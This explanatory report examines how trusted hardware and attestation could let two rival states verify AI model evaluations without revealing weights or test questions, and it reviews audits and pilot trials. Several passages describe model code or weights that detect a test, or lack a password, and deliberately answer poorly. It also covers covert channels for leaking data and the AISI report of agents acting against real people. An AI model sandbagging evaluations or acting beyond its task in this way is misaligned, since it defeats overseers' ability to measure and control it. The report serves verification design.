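| Every GPU is bound to this virtual machine | A report came from a GPU elsewhere | Stops and asks A to explain |

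A check can fail even if A hasn't cheated. Intel warns that its service returns an error if NVIDIA's checking service is slow or offline, and the random number may expire in the meantime. Intel also offers a local checker, but it still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. B has released nothing at this point, so a failure only causes a delay. But A could use repeated "technical problems" to put off a test it expects to fail, so the agreement would need a deadline.

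The first version of Private Processing left out the random number, which was a serious mistake. Hess and colleagues describe how an attacker who broke into one virtual machine once could copy its key and report, then use them to impersonate Meta's servers. The machine could even be one the attacker had bought privately. Meta now includes a random number from the user's phone in every report.

B also needs to read the individual results and apply its own rules instead of relying on a summary. NVIDIA's checking service reduces its results to one overall true or false, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. Kostal and colleagues print a sample result for a whole machine with the overall status "affirming". The same sample lists the CPU's firmware as "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories against it, and lists the GPU's fuses and one group of its firmware as having no reference values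 to compare with. The sample is only an illustration, but it shows that the format allows a favourable summary of details that B might not accept.

### Settings and files outside the measurement

A machine can pass every check in the table and still run code that B has never seen. The audit of Private Processing is good evidence for this because the auditors had the source code and working machines. Six consultants spent most of February 2025 on it and found 28 issues, eight of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fully fixed 16 before launch, partly fixed four, and chose not to fix the other eight, all minor.

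One of the severe issues concerned a settings file that the virtual machine loaded from a disk image. The host machine supplied this image, and the measurement did not cover it. The file set environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes a Linux program load extra code first. An engineer at Meta could have disguised malicious code as a data file, pointed LD_PRELOAD at it and taken over the virtual machine. The launch digest would have stayed the same, so users' phones would have accepted the report. Meta now allows only harmless characters in these settings and rejects LD_PRELOAD.

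The auditors found another vulnerability involving the ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware is present. The hypervisor supplies these tables, which can contain small programs, and Meta had not measured the tables either. Hess and colleagues wrote a table for a fake device. When the virtual machine started, it ran the table's code, which wrote a test value to the memory address they had chosen. Meta has since added a bootloader that verifies the tables.

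In a test between states, A could lower the model's score even without malicious code. Suppose an unmeasured file sets the maximum length of an answer. If A sets the limit to ten tokens, the model fails most of B's tasks, and the machine issues a genuine report with a low score. An instruction placed before every question could have the same effect. Trail of Bits concludes that a TEE must either measure everything it loads or treat it as hostile. For A and B, this means that the measurement must cover every setting that can change the score, or the measured program must reject any value except the agreed one.

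The model is the largest file that B cannot inspect. B has A's commitment to it, but the audit found two ways a hash of a model can mislead. One is that Private Processing originally loaded models from pickle files, a common format that can contain code as well as numbers, and the code runs when a computer opens the file. A could hide code in the weights file that replaces good answers with bad ones, and the hash would still match because A committed to the file with the code already in it. Loading only formats that cannot contain code prevents this, and Meta has fixed the issue.

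The other problem was that Meta hashed each file in a folder and then hashed the results in order of file name, but left out the names themselves. Someone could therefore make the virtual machine load a different file as the model by renaming the files without changing their order. Meta replied that these folders contain no code and that its internal reviews limit the risk. That may be enough inside one company, but B could not rely on A's internal reviews.

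### Changes after launch

The launch measurement describes the virtual machine as it started. Gloria Z points out that an attacker who later takes over the kernel can replace programs, libraries or settings without changing that measurement. Kostal and colleagues treat an attestation result as valid only for the moment the machine collected the evidence. If A connected another GPU afterwards, the old result would no longer describe the machine, so the draft requires the system to block such changes.

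Measurements taken by software are easier to fake than those taken by the CPU. Hess and colleagues reviewed a plan by Meta to load applications as separate packages and have a program inside the virtual machine measure them. They warned that a malicious application that escaped from its package could fake these measurements. The CPU would then sign a report containing a correct launch digest but false information about the application.

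Meta tries to limit such attacks by removing services the virtual machine doesn't need, regularly restarting all its virtual machines and producing a new report for every connection. An evaluation can be stricter, because it is a single job with a known end. A and B could start a fresh virtual machine with no remote login and no way to install updates, run one test and shut it down. An attacker would then have only a few hours and would mainly have to get in through B's questions, A's weights or the hypervisor.

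### Outdated firmware and revoked certificates

Unaltered firmware can still have known security holes, so B must check its version. An AMD chip derives its signing key from a secret fused into it and the version numbers of its firmware. Firmware at one version can also derive the keys for older versions, but not for newer ones. For each combination of chip and version, AMD issues a certificate that includes the version.

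The report also contains a version number, but the firmware fills it in. Private Processing originally relied on this number, so an attacker who had broken into old firmware could have written the latest version number into a report and signed it with the old key, and the phone would have accepted it. WhatsApp now compares the number with AMD's certificate and rejects anything below a minimum built into the app.

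The two states also need someone to set the minimum firmware version. If AMD published a security fix the day before the test, B could reject a machine it had accepted a day earlier, and A might object that neither state had examined the new firmware yet. Both positions would be reasonable, so the states would do well to agree in advance how soon a fix becomes compulsory and whether a test can go ahead in the meantime.

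A chip maker can also revoke a certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. NVIDIA runs an online service that gives the current status of each certificate in the GPU's chain. A controls the machine's network, so it might feed the virtual machine an answer from before a revocation. Hess and colleagues recommend judging the age of such answers by a time that the user's device supplies, and B could supply the time instead. Meta keeps a similar list for its own software and publishes a new one every three hours. Each signature expires after 24 hours, so nobody can use an old list for longer than a day.

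Revocation only helps if the chip maker uses it. Hess and colleagues report that signing keys extracted from AMD processors are freely available online, and that AMD kept issuing certificates for these chips that were valid for seven years. A report signed with one of these keys would pass an ordinary certificate check. The auditors recommended that WhatsApp accept only chips on an approved list, and Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log. A and B could list the identity of every chip in the test machine in their agreement and accept no others.

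### Loaded code, correct code and other code

If the hardware is sound and the measurement complete, a valid report shows that the machine loaded the agreed code. It does not show that the code is correct or that A isn't running something else on other machines, both of which B would also like to know.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers a funding agency that uses an AI model to score research proposals and wants to prove which model and scoring rules it used without revealing them to applicants. Bicakci argues that attestation can prove this but cannot show whether a score is fair or scientifically right. The same limit applies to B's test. If a bug makes the program mark every answer longer than a page as wrong, the model gets a low score and the report is still valid. B has to find such bugs by reading and testing the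 program beforehand. B also has to confirm that the measured file was built from the source code it read, which is hard when two builds of the same code produce different files.

A bigger gap is that the report does not cover A's other machines. Gloria Z notes that even on the machine B has just checked, the hypervisor could start a second virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring. The first virtual machine's report would not reveal the second, because neither has access to the other. Gloria Z roughly estimates that in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1 per cent of the capacity would add up to 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That is the strict limit on training in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Even a report from every GPU in the building would not cover GPUs that A had never declared.

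## How two states can limit the machine to code both have approved

A can load any program into a TEE on its own machine, even one B has never seen, and the chip will measure the program, sign a report and run it. But B sends the key that decrypts its questions only to a machine whose measurement it has approved, so an unapproved program cannot read them. A does the same with the key to its weights. Until both keys arrive, the weights and questions stay encrypted and the test cannot run.

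*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this method nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but questions whether existing hardware is secure enough to use between states. Even with perfectly secure hardware, A and B would have to agree on the code, and each would load something into the machine that the other is not allowed to read.

### How the keys reach the machine

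A key server is a computer that stores a decryption key and releases it only under fixed conditions. In *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the key server checks the attestation report and returns the encrypted key. The paper compares three places to put the server.

The owner of a secret could rent a key server from the cloud company that also runs the machine. This is convenient, but anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account can change the conditions for releasing the key and take it. A server on the owner's premises avoids this risk, but its software has to check attestation reports correctly, which is easy to get wrong. The third option is to keep the key server inside the TEE. For A and B, a server on each state's territory seems best, because neither then depends on the other's staff.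 Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the server for a risky model offline until someone needs it. For a test held a few times a year, an official could connect it by hand.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for an auditor and a model developer who do not trust each other. Adapted to two states, with code review and deletion added, it could run like this:

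1. A and B read the source code of the test program and its operating system, and settle on a final version.
2. Each state compiles that version separately. If both get the same measurement, both sign it as the only approved one.
3. A publishes a commitment to its weights, and B publishes one to its questions.
4. Both copy their encrypted files to the machine, which starts a fresh virtual machine without permanent storage.
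5. The virtual machine creates a key pair and sends its attestation reports to both states, which check them independently.
6. Each state's key server sends its key, encrypted for the virtual machine. If either key misses an agreed deadline, the virtual machine shuts down.
7. The program decrypts the files, compares them with the commitments and runs the model on the questions. It does this in a sandbox, an enclosure with no network connection from which code cannot alter the rest of the program.
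8. The program sends both states the same signed result, in a format they fixed beforehand.
9. The virtual machine shuts down, staff cut the power, and both states destroy the keys they made for the session.

The order of steps 5 and 6 matters. Gloria Z warns that if the machine accepts weights or data before the parties have accepted its report, it will hold secrets for a time without anyone outside having checked it.

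Cutting the power in step 9 is a precaution against data left in GPU memory. According to *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), H100 and H200 GPUs cannot by themselves guarantee that they retain nothing between jobs, so operators have to switch them off and on again.

The encrypted files may survive on a disk or in a recording of the network traffic. Harack and colleagues point out that a state could store such data for years and decrypt it once it has a suitable quantum computer. Step 6 is the weak point because quantum computers threaten the common kinds of public-key encryption. If B broke the encryption around A's key, it could decrypt the weights file too. Newer schemes should resist this attack, and the two states would be wise to require one.

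### Reading the code together

Once A's key is inside the machine, only the approved program controls what happens to the weights, so both states need to read all of its code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program contain no secrets, because anybody with a copy could extract them. It should be a general loader that decrypts a model, feeds it the inputs and collects the outputs. The same program can then serve many models and will rarely change, so A and B could spend months on one review and rely on it for years.

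Microsoft and Huawei already let foreign governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms, as Harack and colleagues note. A test program that contains no secrets doesn't need such a room, so A and B could each take a copy home, and they could also publish it. Harack and colleagues favour publishing as much of the verification system as possible and rewarding outsiders who find flaws, while keeping the content of the tests secret.

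The operating system is harder to review because an ordinary Linux system contains far more code than two teams could read closely. Gloria Z describes a stripped-down version with only the kernel, the program that starts everything else, and the application. It has no command line, remote login, software installer or Bluetooth driver. Ideally it would have no kernel either, but the GPU's driver needs one.

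A and B cannot fully review NVIDIA's closed-source software. They can compare hashes to check that they use the same CUDA files, but they cannot check everything those files do.

### Getting the same hash twice

The machine runs compiled code, which people cannot easily read. If A compiled the code, it could add a function that copies B's questions, and that function would not appear in the source code B had approved. The usual remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same file. A and B each compile the program and compare hashes. If the hashes match, B knows that the approved measurement belongs to the source code it read.

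In practice, few applications that run in TEEs can be rebuilt from source and checked. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 such applications, of which only 27 came with both source code and something to compare the result with. The researchers reproduced seven of these from the public instructions and three more after the developers supplied missing details. The other 105 applications, or 91 per cent, could not be reproduced.

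Some causes were trivial. Microsoft's CCF, a framework for shared databases, gave the right measurement only when the researchers compiled it in a folder with the same path as on Microsoft's build server. Gramine, a tool for running ordinary programs in an older Intel TEE, needed a different version of Linux from the one in its instructions. Other causes were in the software's design. TEE versions of the web server NGINX and the database MongoDB create a new certificate for each build, so no two builds can match. The developers of 11 of the 17 applications that remained unreproducible never replied, and the full cause in those cases is unknown.

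Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers, and ten said that they did not prioritise reproducibility. One who did said, "It's not a feature. It's an assumption." Most of the projects in the sample used Intel's older technology, and none was built for a treaty, so the 91 per cent figure reflects developers' habits more than what A and B could achieve. Tools that fix the exact version of every component seem to help. Three of the seven non-academic projects that used them were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 whose build system the researchers could not identify. A and B could use such tools from the start. They would also have to keep keys and certificates out of the build and add them after attestation, as the protocol above does.

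*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) notes that reproducible builds require access to all the build tools, a build environment without random variation, and about as much computing power as the original build. Two states can easily provide all this. But if A and B used the same doctored compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program), they would produce the same doctored program and their hashes would match. The states should therefore include the build tools in their joint review, and each should obtain its copies independently. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration that the build process for an Intel TEE program downloaded tools over an unprotected connection, where an attacker could have replaced them.

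An alternative to a reproducible build is an attestable build, in which a TEE compiles the program and signs a statement that links the hash of the source code to the hash of the compiled program. Nobody has to repeat the build, but both states have to trust the hardware for this step as well, and they need to know that the build software compiles the code faithfully. *Kettle* (2026) describes a system that solves the second problem by making the build software itself reproducible. If both states may read the source code, an ordinary reproducible build is simpler and requires less trust. An attestable build becomes useful when one state will not show its source code.

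### When A's model code is secret

A may well have such code. A model consists of weights and of code that specifies how to calculate with them, and Harack and colleagues think the code may be the most sensitive part because it contains many of the developer's discoveries. Yet if B cannot read it, the code could look for signs of a test. It might notice that the machine has no network connection, or that one question after another concerns pathogens, and then give poor answers. Harack and colleagues also describe code that makes a model perform badly unless the question contains a password. (A can train the weights to do the same, which a review of the code alone would miss.)

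The simplest solution is for A to give up this secret. Schnabl and colleagues suggest including public model code in the open part of the system. A would then reveal how its model is built but keep the trained weights hidden.

If A refuses, the approved program can limit the information the secret code receives. It could pass the code only the text so far and accept only probabilities for the next token in return. Without a clock, files or a count of earlier questions, the code has less information for detecting a test, but it could still detect one from the subject of the question.

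In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) proposes a way for B to check A's code without reading it. A public auditing program runs in a TEE, examines A's source code and signs the verdict together with the code's hash. An attestable build then links that hash to the compiled program, and the measurement of the test machine shows that this program is running. B compares the hashes at each step to confirm that the running code passed the audit.

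Imamura's prototype, the only trial of the method so far, checked Python scripts for syntax errors and common security mistakes. Auditing A's code would be much harder, because A might have hidden a test detector in it on purpose. A could also run many audits and show B only the favourable ones, so the agreement would have to specify which audits count. Imamura wants a neutral third party to operate the auditing machine, because a state with physical access and a motive to cheat might forge the verdict.

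B could also test the secret code by its results. Harack and colleagues suggest using the code to train small models on known data, to estimate how quickly ability grows with model size. If A's large model scored far below what that rate predicts, B would have reason to ask why.

### When B's test is secret

B has a stronger case for secrecy, since a test loses its value once A can train its model to pass it. But B could also use a secret test to learn A's secrets. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test of whether A's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The result could reveal a weakness in A's armed forces and has nothing to do with biological weapons.

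A would therefore want to check the questions before they reach its model. Because A cannot read them, a program would have to check them. B would then worry that this program might leak the questions and would want to check the program, and so on. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. They list several approaches but do not claim to solve it.

One option is to let assessors from neutral states read the questions. They can use judgement that a program lacks, but no one can wipe their memories afterwards. Harack and colleagues consider letting each assessor send out only one bit per judgement, and banning assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live in isolation. Such terms might be acceptable in a crisis, but are hard to imagine for a routine test.

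Public checking programs are easier to arrange. B could study them and write questions that get past them, but this would take effort. Several states could also develop private checkers, compare the results, and investigate more closely if the results differed.

The remaining approaches require B to declare what its test is for. Suppose B declares 400 questions about laboratory work with pathogens. The program could replace a random half of them with public questions of the same kind. If the model's score changed sharply, B's questions probably measure something else. Alternatively, B could commit to its questions before seeing the checking program. If it had misdescribed them, it would have to risk exposure or refuse a plainly harmless check in front of other states. Each check of this kind works only once, because B can prepare for it the next time.

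A keeps the right to refuse a test it considers abusive. This protects its secrets, but frequent refusals would look like evasion, and B could not easily tell a justified refusal from a dishonest one.

### An AI reviewer inside the machine

An AI model can read all the questions and then lose all memory of them when the machine shuts down. Shumailov and colleagues at Google propose using a model this way as a trusted third party. The two sides agree on the model, its instructions, the inputs it accepts and the outputs it may give. Here the states might instruct the model to decide whether every question concerns biology and falls within B's declared purpose, and allow it to answer only "yes" or "no". *NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies a similar idea to the sale of inventions. AI agents acting for the buyer and the seller examine the secret invention inside a TEE, and only the agreed outcome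 leaves it.

Unlike a simple filter for forbidden words, the reviewer can judge meaning, but it gives no proof that its judgement is correct. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, partly because instructions in ordinary language are imprecise.

Both states can fully check the AI reviewer only if its weights are public, but then B can run the same model on its own computers and reword a hidden question about camouflage until the reviewer lets it through. A secret reviewer would be harder to fool, but one state would have to supply it and the other would have to accept a reviewer it could not examine. An AI reviewer is therefore useful for catching careless or obvious abuse, but much less reliable against a state that prepares for it.

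### Counting the bits that leave

Limiting the size of the result prevents B from extracting the model's weights through its test results, even if every reviewer misses code written to do so. N yes-or-no results have 2ᴺ possible combinations, so they carry at most N bits of information. A trillion weights at 8 bits each amount to 8 × 10¹² bits. If each test returned a thousand results, B would need at least eight billion tests to extract them all, which would take about 22 million years at one test a day.

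Test results can leak a short secret. Suppose A's model has learned the location of a secret military site. B could write a series of tests whose yes-or-no results spell out the location in binary. The Earth's surface measures about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so 49 bits are enough to identify a single square metre.

| What leaves the machine | Most it can carry | What would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Whether the model recognises one camouflage pattern |
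| One score from 0 to 1,000 | Just under 10 bits | The answers to nine yes-or-no questions |
| 1,000 separate yes-or-no results | 1,000 bits | Three 256-bit encryption keys |
| 1,000 written answers of 500 tokens, at 17 bits a token | 8.5 million bits | About a megabyte of technical documents |
| For comparison: a trillion weights | 8 × 10¹² bits | The whole model |

The same channel can also leak B's test to A. A's model sees the questions, and A could train it to encode them in which answers it gets right or wrong. If A received 1,000 separate results, it could recover up to 1,000 bits about the test. Both states are therefore safer if only a single aggregate score is released, as in the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues.

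Even if the program releases only a single score, it should give each question equal weight, or B could make one hidden question decide the outcome. B could also run the test twice, once with the camouflage question and once without, and compare the totals. If the model answers consistently, a difference of one point reveals its answer to that question. The agreement should limit the total number of bits released across all tests of a model, including repeats.

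The budget must also include everything else an outsider can observe about the result. Harack and colleagues warn that someone could hide data in timestamps or in the last digits of decimal numbers. If the result could arrive at any second within an hour, its timing alone could carry almost 12 bits, more than the score. The program should therefore send a whole number in a message of fixed length at a fixed time, and error messages should follow the same rule.

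A small budget limits what B can learn. B cannot tell from a bare "pass" whether the model came close to the threshold, or whether a fault in the program made half the answers unreadable. B might reasonably ask for a score and a count of unreadable answers, which would take about 20 bits.

The budget also lets A check B's questions with a secret reviewer that B does not have to trust. A could run the reviewer on the questions in a separate sandbox and let it output only "accept" or "reject", so at most one bit about the questions could leave. A might reject a fair test, so B would need a right to appeal, perhaps to the neutral assessors.

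### Locking the model until both states release their keys

The protocol protects A's weights, but A can still use its model before the test because it has an unencrypted copy. Harack and colleagues propose double encryption to prevent this. The hardware that trains the model encrypts the finished weights with one key from A and another from B before releasing them, so neither state can read the file alone. For the test, both states send their keys to the approved machine. If the model passes, B gives its key to A, which can then remove both layers of encryption. B still cannot read the weights because it never receives A's key.

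This puts pressure on A to cooperate. Training a large model is expensive, and if something looks inconsistent, B can withhold its key so that A cannot use the model until it has answered B's doubts. If the agreement collapsed during such a dispute, A would have to train the model again.

The lock does not help if A has kept another copy of the weights. B would therefore also have to approve the code on the training machines, and that code would have to recognise and encrypt any weights leaving them while letting ordinary results through. This is a much larger task than controlling one test machine, because training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs, far more than NVIDIA's confidential mode can protect as one group. Harack and colleagues add that encryption could slow data transfers and does not stop leaks through side channels.

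The arrangement also carries a risk for A, because B could withhold its key just to delay a rival. The two states could reduce this risk by having the approved program send B's key to A automatically when the model passes, since the key is already in the machine for the test. But B could then no longer keep the model locked while questioning a suspicious result.

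## What trial evaluations inside trusted hardware have shown

No two rival states have publicly run a test like the one A owes B. Since 2024, four groups have run smaller versions, all on cloud companies' machines. Three used public models and public questions in place of secrets. In the latest test, both the model's owner and the testers had real secrets to protect.

| Trial | Hardware | Model | Test | Real secrets | Time and cost |
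|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, 2024 | AMD CPU and one H100, Microsoft's cloud | GPT-2 | Five rows of a biology question set | None | 28 minutes, no price given |
| University of Cambridge, 2025 | CPU only, Amazon's cloud | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | None | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |
| Nokia Bell Labs, 2026 | Intel and AMD CPUs and one H100, Microsoft's cloud | SmolLM, 135 million weights | Public science questions | None | 65 minutes, no price given |
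| Google DeepMind with AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Intel CPU and one H100, Google's cloud | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unreleased prompts about harmful content | Weights and prompts | Not published |

### A rehearsal with public files

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 trial ("secure enclave" is another name for a TEE). Anthropic played A, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, played B. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, its software for computing on another organisation's data without seeing it. The trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's weights.

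Each side first shared a mock file with invented contents in the same format as its secret file. A researcher used the mock files to write the test program. Both organisations then read and approved the program and could check the attestation. The TEE then fetched the real files over encrypted connections. Only the researcher who had proposed the test received the result, and the machine then shut down.

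A and B would also need something like the mock files, because B has to write a program that works with a model it has never seen. A crash halfway through would waste the session and might look like sabotage.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 27 minutes or so agreeing on what to run. A and B can learn almost nothing from the computing time, because the trial used only five rows of data and a very small model. They would probably need much longer than 27 minutes to agree, since neither organisation in the trial was risking a secret and the researcher could see the whole design of the model.

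Participants found the technical detail tiring and asked for something as simple as the padlock a browser shows for a secure connection. That would suit a company that tests models every week, but B needs to see the individual checks.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed their system for the company that owns a model, the auditor that tests it, and users who want to know that the model they are using is the one the auditor tested. Their protocol has three steps.

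1. **Preparation** is optional. A TEE takes the full model and quantises it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. The TEE then signs a statement that the file with hash H(M′) came from the file with hash H(M).
2. **In the audit**, a fresh TEE runs the auditor's test on the company's model, much as in the states' protocol, and produces one aggregate result, R. It signs a statement that ties R to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log.
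3. **In use**, another TEE downloads those statements and loads the model, and stops if the model's hash does not match. It answers a user's prompt with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and R.

The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which offer a TEE on the CPU but not on a GPU. To make Llama 3.1 8B fit, they quantised it from 16 bits per weight to 4. They played all the roles themselves and used three public tests, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (summarising news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic answers). For comparison, they ran the same tests without a TEE on two sizes of CPU machine and on a GPU.

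| | TEE, 4 CPU cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | No TEE, L40S GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference (1 = identical) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
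| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

With the same number of cores, the model ran only about 10 per cent slower in the TEE. The TEE roughly doubled the price, because it needs a larger machine and leaves half of that machine's cores outside the protected area. Schnabl and colleagues put the total cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but in their table that is the figure for the four-core machine without a TEE, and the ratio with the TEE is about 48.

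Nearly all of this overhead comes from using a CPU. The team guessed that a GPU version could reduce it to about a factor of five, and later measurements on Blackwell GPUs showed a much lower overhead than that. Even the slow prototype would be affordable for a state, since 400 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 30 hours and cost less than $12.

The low scores are a bigger problem for B than the price. On MMLU, the quantised model in the TEE scored 7.5 points lower than the 16-bit model on the GPU. Excluding answers that the program could not read raises the quantised model's accuracy from 51.4 to 57.4 per cent, so bad formatting probably explains much of the gap. Lower scores hurt an ordinary developer, but they help A because it needs a low score.

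A could exploit this during preparation. The signed statement proves that the small file came from the large one, but the two may differ in ability. In a separate experiment outside the TEE, Schnabl and colleagues found that the model scored about the same on MMLU at 8 bits per weight (57.5 per cent of readable answers correct) as at 4 bits (56.2 per cent). At 2 bits it lost accuracy mainly because it gave more unreadable answers. B should therefore insist on testing the version that A will release, or at least use public questions to measure how much ability the compression removes.

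Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on several makers' TEEs, so that people can decide later whose signature to trust. But this puts the weights and questions in every one of those TEEs, and breaking any one of them is enough to leak both. A and B would have to weigh a more credible result against a greater risk of leaks.

### Certificates that outsiders can check later

A third state that took no part in the test may want to know the result. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a system built at Nokia Bell Labs for a commercial version of this problem, in which a company wants to buy a dataset, a model or a piece of software that the seller will not show before the sale.

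A small program called the controller runs in its own Intel TEE. It alone administers a confidential virtual machine with an H100, which runs the tests without a network connection. The controller uses a key bound to its attestation to sign a certificate containing the hashes of the model, the test program and the results. Anyone can check this certificate, even after both machines have shut down.

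Akkus and Rimac produced certificates for twelve public datasets, models and pieces of software. The longest of the three model tests ran SmolLM, with 135 million weights, on the difficult science questions of the GPQA benchmark, and used about 119 watt-hours. They give no times for the same jobs without a TEE, so the slowdown is unknown. The model can stay secret in this design, but the test program has to be public, so B would have to keep anything sensitive in a separate data file.

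The certificate also records an estimate of where the machine was, which CACTEE bases on the cloud company's own information and on how long signals take to reach servers in known places. An estimate of the country could be useful in an agreement that bans testing or training in certain places. But Akkus and Rimac concede that a dishonest cloud company could send the traffic through a relay, and they are still looking for a reliable way to detect this.

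### The first trial with real secrets

Google DeepMind announced the fourth trial on August 27, 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) identifies the main concern as contamination, in which a model sees test questions during training, making its score unreliable. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the trial was new because two organisations trusted TEEs with their actual secrets, whereas the participants in 2024 had used public files.

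Google contributed the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and by then fairly old model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with prompts that the industry group MLCommons had held in reserve and that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. This second test is the closest anyone has publicly come to the case of A and B across a border, because a government body tested a foreign company's secret model, although Singapore and Google are partners.

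In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) propose a new way to check model code that must stay partly secret. The owner shows the tester its code with the sensitive parts blacked out. Software in the TEE checks that these parts use only functions from an approved list, such as the arithmetic in the open-source library PyTorch, and none that can send data anywhere. The tester then knows that the hidden code cannot leak the prompts, without learning how the model works.

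For B, this solves only half of the problem, because the hidden code could still recognise a test by its subject and give poor answers.

The method was also hard to apply. Google would have had to rewrite the model's software to use only open-source parts, which was too much work for the project. Some of the code therefore went into the machine without inspection or the automatic check, which AVERI knew and accepted. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the operating system and get the same hash either, because the build requires Google's private signing keys.

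Trask and colleagues argue that a TEE is trustworthy if the cloud company and the chip maker are unlikely to conspire against the user. In this trial, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, and its own service checked and signed the attestation. AVERI could reasonably accept that, because its main worry was that its prompts might end up in training data, and Google would gain little from attacking its own machines to read a benchmark. B cannot assume the same of A when A owns the data centre.

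AVERI's staff also decrypted and graded the model's answers themselves. Google had little reason to object, because it already sells access to this model. For an unreleased model, complete answers would reveal far more information than the single score A would want to permit.

The participants published no scores, running time or cost. The overhead of below 5 per cent mentioned in *Double Blind Evals* is NVIDIA's general figure for the H100, not a measurement from the trial. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does, much as in 2024.

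### Who pays for the machinery

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, WhatsApp's Private Processing, Google's Private AI Compute and Tinfoil's service for businesses use TEEs on a far larger scale than any of these trials. Google Cloud now hosts part of Apple's system on Intel CPUs and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, nearly the same equipment that A and B would use. These services mainly have to protect the user's data from the provider, while a test between states has to protect each side from the other.

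Some researchers hope that this market will pay for much of what verification needs. The closest published version of the argument is in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, hosted by FAR.AI with the Center for AI Safety. It singles out proof of which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. AI companies want such proof in case an employee or a hacker tampers with a model that customers are using. Anthropic has publicly promised a prototype that would sign a model's outputs to tie them to particular weights. If enough customers want this, the states could buy most of the equipment instead of developing it, and years of commercial use would already have exposed many of its faults.

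Firms gain little from chips that can resist states. A bank that rents a GPU wants protection from a curious administrator or a careless supplier, and it will not pay much more for a chip that could withstand months of attack in a national laboratory. A chip maker also has little reason to build a chip that its own government cannot break into.

Ten consultants from NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on a commercial security review of Google's Private AI Compute, but the review did not cover the underlying AMD platform. Akkus and Rimac likewise assume that the hardware is sound and do not consider physical attacks.

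Consumers also want some features that would be a nuisance in a test. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a memory that persists between sessions and works across a user's devices, whereas A and B want a machine that retains no data.

So far, philanthropy has paid for much of the software that lets two parties that distrust each other share a machine. Good Ventures, a foundation, lists a grant of $10,943,400 over two years to OpenMined for using PySyft and TEEs to evaluate frontier models. NIST, the US standards institute, plans to use OpenMined's software for its own evaluations. The argument that the market will fund this technology is therefore convincing for encrypted GPUs and attestation services but weak for protection against a state, which A and B should expect to fund themselves.

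### Tests that do not fit in a closed box

None of the four trials used more than one GPU. A machine with eight Blackwell GPUs can run a much larger model in confidential mode, but nobody has published a test between two parties on one. In May, *AViD Workshop 2026* still described confidential computing as generally impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Using more GPUs also creates more ways for information to leak. After the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how a model is built, and called for research on this before anyone scales up.

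The trials also tested models that only answer prompts, whereas many of the most worrying abilities belong to agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened the controls on internet access and began to monitor the agents in real time.

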